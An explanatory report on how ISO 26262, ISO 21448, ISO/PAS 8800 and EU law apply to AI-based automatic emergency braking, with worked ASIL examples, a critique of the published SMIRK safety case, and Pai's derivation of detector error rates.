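Track tests evaluate a finished car in a few dozen situations. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover the earlier work, in which a company designs the system and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 deals with harm from a system that works as designed, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for components that use AI.

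### How ISO 26262 rates a fault

Tesla's October 2021 recall concerned a fault in this sense, because an update had disrupted communication between two chips, causing cars to brake for no reason. Under ISO 26262, engineers first identify what the car might wrongly do, whatever the cause, and then rate it on three scales in each driving situation.

| Scale | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
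| Severity | S1: light or moderate injuries | S3: injuries that people may not survive |
| Exposure | E1: a very rare driving situation | E4: more than 10% of driving time |
| Controllability | C1: at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm | C3: fewer than 90% could |

The standard uses a table to combine the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. The result is the same as adding the class numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Exposure refers to the driving situation, not the fault, so engineers can't lower the level by arguing that the fault is rare.

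The level determines how much evidence the company needs. At ASIL D, dangerous random failures of the electronics must occur less than once per 100 million hours, or 5 billion km at 50 km/h. Software has no such limit, and higher levels instead require more thorough reviews and tests, and more independent checking.

### Full braking on an empty motorway

Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h on a dry motorway and a fault makes it brake at 9 m/s² until it stops. Another car is one second (33 metres) behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. The second car hits the first after 3.2 seconds, at a closing speed of 49 km/h.

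Engineers would probably rate the severity S3, since the vehicle behind could be a lorry. Many people spend more than a tenth of their driving time on motorways with traffic behind them, which makes the exposure E4. Few drivers following one second behind could avoid the crash, so controllability is C3. These ratings add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D. The ratings are judgements, so a company that counts only the time with somebody close behind might choose E3 and arrive at ASIL C for the same hazard.

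If the whole chain had to meet ASIL D, so would the neural network that finds obstacles. This is hard because the standard's software methods assume that engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement, which nobody can do for millions of learned weights. Designers therefore often limit how hard or how long the system may brake, or how much it may reduce the car's speed. The table shows the gap the driver behind needs to avoid contact, with the same speed and reaction time as above.

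| Braking that a fault could cause | Speed lost | Gap the driver behind needs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s² until the car stops | 120 km/h | 50 m |
| 9 m/s² for at most one second | 32 km/h | 14 m |
| 9 m/s² until the car is 20 km/h slower | 20 km/h | 8 m |
| 4 m/s² until the car stops | 120 km/h | 8 m |

At 120 km/h, a car 8 metres behind is following by only a quarter of a second, so with either of the last two limits almost any driver behind could avoid a crash, and any remaining crashes would be milder. If the severity and controllability ratings fell to S2 and C2, the total would be 8, or ASIL B. A small program in the brake controller can enforce the limit by checking every braking request. That program has to meet the higher level, but people can read and test all of it. The perception software then needs to meet only ASIL B.

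The limit also applies in real emergencies. A car limited to one second of full braking would hit a stopped car at 48 km/h if it started from 80 km/h. The US standard requires no contact from 80 km/h, which takes about 2.5 seconds of full braking, so a carmaker can't meet it with a one-second limit. One alternative is to allow gentle braking when only one sensor detects an obstacle and full braking when the camera and radar agree.

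Under ISO 26262, failing to brake usually gets a lower rating than braking unnecessarily, because the driver can still brake. Borg and colleagues rated both hazards in a workshop for SMIRK, their simulated pedestrian AEB system. They judged missing a pedestrian to be more severe but highly controllable, and unnecessary braking to be severe and almost impossible to control. The standard therefore gives driver-assistance designers more reason to prevent false braking than missed braking, even though a pedestrian may die if the system fails to brake.

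### ISO 21448: harm without a fault

The cars that hit a dummy wearing reflective strips in the IIHS tests had not malfunctioned. Their sensors and computers worked, and the software behaved as trained. ISO 26262 is of little use for such collisions because it addresses hazards caused by malfunctions, so in 2022 ISO published ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". ISO 21448 also covers misuse that a company could foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car has AEB, but it excludes deliberate attacks.

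Engineers first look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. Examples are reflective strips on black clothing for some detectors and a bridge over the road for a radar without height data. If the resulting risk is too high, the company has to change the system or restrict where it operates, then assess it again.

A company needs different methods for the hazardous scenarios it knows about and the ones it doesn't. Engineers can build a test for a known scenario and repeat it until the system passes. They can find unknown scenarios only by exploring, for example through long drives on public roads or automated searches in a simulator. A pedestrian wearing the strips was an unknown hazardous scenario for the makers of those cars until somebody tried it, assuming the makers had not tested it themselves. Each scenario found this way becomes a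 known one, and at the end the company has to estimate how likely customers are to meet one it hasn't found.

The company also needs an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk may remain, such as one rear-end collision caused by false braking per 100 million km. This criterion and the share of false activations that end in a collision determine how often the system may brake falsely. ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe either number. A company can follow the whole process with a lax criterion, or with an estimate of the share that it can't support, so an assessor should look at those two numbers first.

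The work continues after the car goes on sale, because customers drive many more miles in total than test drivers. The company has to collect reports from the field, look for new triggering conditions in them and decide whether the risk is still acceptable. Tesla's customers, for example, reported braking on sunny days with shadows on the road.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that needs less agreement among countries than a full standard. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it complements the two older standards and applies where AI contributes to the risk of a safety-critical function. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a machine-learning model that estimates battery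 charge, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, and engineers allocate safety requirements to them from the ordinary ISO 26262 process.

For AEB, the company has to define the inputs the detector must handle, including distances, lighting and types of clothing, and then show that the training and test data cover them. It also has to set measurable performance requirements, based partly on weaknesses that field reports reveal. Reviewers of hand-written software concentrate on the code, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that with a learned detector the focus moves to the data and the tools.

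The third subject is monitoring in the car, especially for inputs unlike the training data. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a separate monitor that people can verify, which checks the learned component while it runs and puts the system into a safe state when something looks wrong. That works well where a safe state exists, but an AEB system has none when it receives an unfamiliar image, because the car may hit a person if it ignores the image or be hit from behind if it brakes.

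The standards cover language models less well than they cover detectors. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) found that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for language models in vehicles, and identified delay as one of the most pressing problems. Delay was also a pressing problem for Dual-AEB.

### A complete safety case: SMIRK

Carmakers rarely publish their safety cases, but Borg and colleagues published the complete safety case for SMIRK, including the code, data and test records. They combined ISO 21448 with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS has six stages, which cover the scope of the safety argument, the model's requirements, the data, training, testing and installing the model in the system. Completing all six produces 34 pieces of evidence.

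When SMIRK's radar finds an object with a time to collision (TTC) below 4 seconds, a YOLO detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A guard checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If a detected pedestrian passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can. Borg and colleagues restricted the system to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

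#### From the system to the data

SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. To brake when it should, its detector must recognise pedestrians whenever the radar's estimated time to collision is below 4 seconds. To avoid braking when it shouldn't, the system must reject objects unlike the training data.

The second translation does not account for pedestrians who walk up to the road and stop. They look exactly like the training data, but braking for them would still be wrong. At 70 km/h a car needs to start full braking only about 1.1 seconds before impact, so a system that brakes 4 seconds before impact would brake for many people who were about to stop. No later test could reveal this unnecessary braking, because in all 25 pedestrian scenarios the car would have hit the person unless it braked.

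Next, the researchers set numerical requirements for the detector, such as identifying pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 percent accuracy. The data had to include pedestrians at 10 to 100 metres, at every angle and at speeds up to 15 km/h, with bounding boxes at most 10 percent larger than the person. The researchers then generated 4,928 simulated scenes with eight human figures and 100 scenes with simple shapes such as cones and cubes.

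The detector was trained on figures of three adults. Engineers who had not worked on it ran the final test on figures of a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, none of which had been used in training.

#### The test results

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
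| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives, and adding the guard brought the rate within it. However, the original requirement for the last row allowed only 1 percent of sequences to have two or more misses, while the test report used 3 percent. The system with the guard fails the original requirement. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, and a reviewer who checked the results only against the table's limits would have agreed.

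The guard is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. It was trained only on the training images, so it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, and SMIRK rejects an object when the error exceeds a threshold. In the final test, the guard rejected all the simple shapes. Within 80 metres, it cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, about nine extra misses for each false positive removed.

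All of those extra misses happened within 50 metres, and 2,546 of the 2,762 involved the construction worker. The guard had evidently learned what people look like in three office and casual outfits, and classified people in work clothes as something else. Once the guard rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it permanently. The researchers switched the guard off below 10 metres, where it couldn't tell people from cylinders.

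In simulations of the complete system, the car braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided the person in 23. In one of the two collisions, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. Braking at 9 m/s² stops a car from that speed in 14 metres, so something after the detector probably delayed the brakes. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with simple shapes, but with so few runs the true rate of false braking could be as high as 21 percent. Real roads also contain many objects that look more like a person than simple shapes do.

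#### What the case claims

Borg and colleagues claim only that their evidence is sufficient for the learned component within SMIRK's narrow conditions, and they warn against ever using the system in a real vehicle. The simulated scenery hardly varies apart from moving clouds. All human figures have the same radar echo, as do all shapes, so the radar tests are easier than real conditions. The researchers expect their requirements to carry over to real cars better than their data or tests would.

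The case is valuable mainly because anyone can inspect it and find the changed limit, the construction worker or the lack of pedestrians who stop. For a car on sale, only the carmaker can do that.

### From a tolerable failure rate to a detector's error rates

The researchers took SMIRK's 93 percent from an example in the AMLAS guidance, not from a calculation of risk, and then checked that the system could meet it. The opposite approach starts with a tolerable failure rate and derives the performance the detector needs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. The system can also brake, but the calculation covers only the warning.

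Pai classes a missing warning as a minor failure because the pilots should see the sign themselves. Aviation guidance allows such failures a probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai uses a fault tree, which splits a failure into its possible causes, to work out the sign detector's share of that probability. With an average of two signs per flight, the detector may fail to report a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi runs.

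The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the software reports a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of them. It therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in 7 or more. If each image has the same probability p of a miss, and misses are independent, the probability of failure is

P = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. P reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 12 percent. Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent, which gives a failure probability of about 0.5 in 10,000. So a detector that misses one image in ten can be part of a system that fails once in 20,000 runs.

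Pai leaves false detections to future work, but the same formula applies to them if someone sets a tolerable rate. The table assumes that the system may also report a sign that isn't there in 2 out of 10,000 runs.

| Detections needed out of 12 | Misses allowed per image | False detections allowed per image |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 5% |
| 6 | 12% | 8% |
| 7 | 8% | 12% |

Requiring more detections before braking lets the system tolerate more false detections but fewer misses. The harm that each error may cause now determines the limits of this trade-off.

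#### The assumption that carries the result

The calculation assumes that errors are independent from one image to the next. If a sign is dirty and the detector misses it in one image, it will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, the detector finds a sign in either all 12 images or none. The detector would still miss signs in 10 percent of images and meet Pai's requirement, but the system would fail in 10 percent of runs, 500 times the tolerable rate.

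Pai acknowledges that successive video images are not independent, but says he assumes independence only to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify on real sequences. This is sound only if engineers test the system's failure rate on whole approaches, because the detector in the extreme case would pass a test of the per-image rate. Pai also argues that requirements based on random errors are safe because random errors lie between the best and the worst possible behaviour. This argument fails because errors that cluster are worse than random ones.

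In a car, the problem is worse for false braking because the camera may deliver 72,000 images an hour. In the earlier example with a three-frame rule, false confirmations rose from one every 14 hours to about one a minute when false detections came in runs. Carmakers can use Pai's method, but they have to replace the formula with measurements of how long errors last.

Three other assumptions matter: the scene contains nothing that resembles the sign, the camera works, and the miss rate stays the same over the years. The first is unrealistic on a city street. The minor severity rating also depends on an attentive pilot, but AEB is meant for drivers who aren't paying attention.

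### What the law requires

None of the three ISO documents is a law. In Europe and other places that apply UN rules, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale. Regulation 152 requires carmakers to document their safety concept for AEB and show the authority how the system responds to faults. ISO 26262 is the usual way to prepare that evidence, but the regulation doesn't require it. China has adopted ISO 26262 as a recommended national standard. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA decided against requiring development documents for AEB. The standards still have force through contracts between carmakers and suppliers, and in court, where a company that ignored them would struggle to show it had taken reasonable care.

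The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside approval under certain EU laws. Providers of high-risk systems must normally meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. However, most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section B of its Annex I. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* shows that these include the vehicle approval laws. The 2024 wording, which the US research group ETO reproduces, already contained this exemption.

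Under the Act, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account in future vehicle rules. The European Commission's *Article 109* contains the clause for the regulation on vehicle safety. That clause belongs to an article on automated vehicles, so a similar clause in the general approval regulation is more relevant to AEB in a car with a human driver. Both clauses bind the people who write the rules, so carmakers have nothing to comply with under them until the rules change.

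An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 kept this arrangement. It also redefines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). AEB meets both tests. The explanatory text excludes systems used only for convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Adaptive cruise control could be included or excluded, because its purpose is mostly comfort but the Tesla complaints show that it can brake sharply on a motorway.

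The amendment also lets EU countries permit road tests of AI in vehicles before approval, under a plan that the company agrees with the authorities. According to Leaseurope, the European association of leasing companies, the high-risk rules for AI inside products start on 2 August 2028. That date changes little for AEB because of the exemption.

### Process or performance

Critics of the standards argue that a company can follow every step and still sell a system that performs badly. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* makes a more specific criticism of ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves in some conditions, and that the older standards don't explain how. The gap seems to exist for AEB too, since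 SMIRK's developers produced all 34 pieces of evidence but still took the central accuracy figure from an example in a guidance document.

Defenders of process evidence reply that nobody can measure very rare failures. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system meets the ASIL D rate of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, cars would have to drive about 15 billion km without a dangerous failure. Li Auto's customers drove a billion km in six months, so they would need more than seven years, and the company would have to start again with each new version. The aviation industry has long accepted this limit. Pai points out that its guidelines for conventional software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and require more careful development as the possible harm grows. European regulators have now proposed numerical targets for learned components, in addition to careful development.

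The process also determines what a test can find. Testing exposed the weakness of SMIRK's guard only because the data plan kept the construction worker out of training. A test on the three adults in the training data would have missed it.

The defenders are right about electronic faults, which are too rare to measure on the road, but their argument is much weaker for false activations caused by perception errors. A carmaker that aims for one false activation per million km can check that rate with about 3 million km of driving, which fleets in shadow mode cover quickly. Regulators therefore have no good reason to accept documents instead of a measured rate for these errors.
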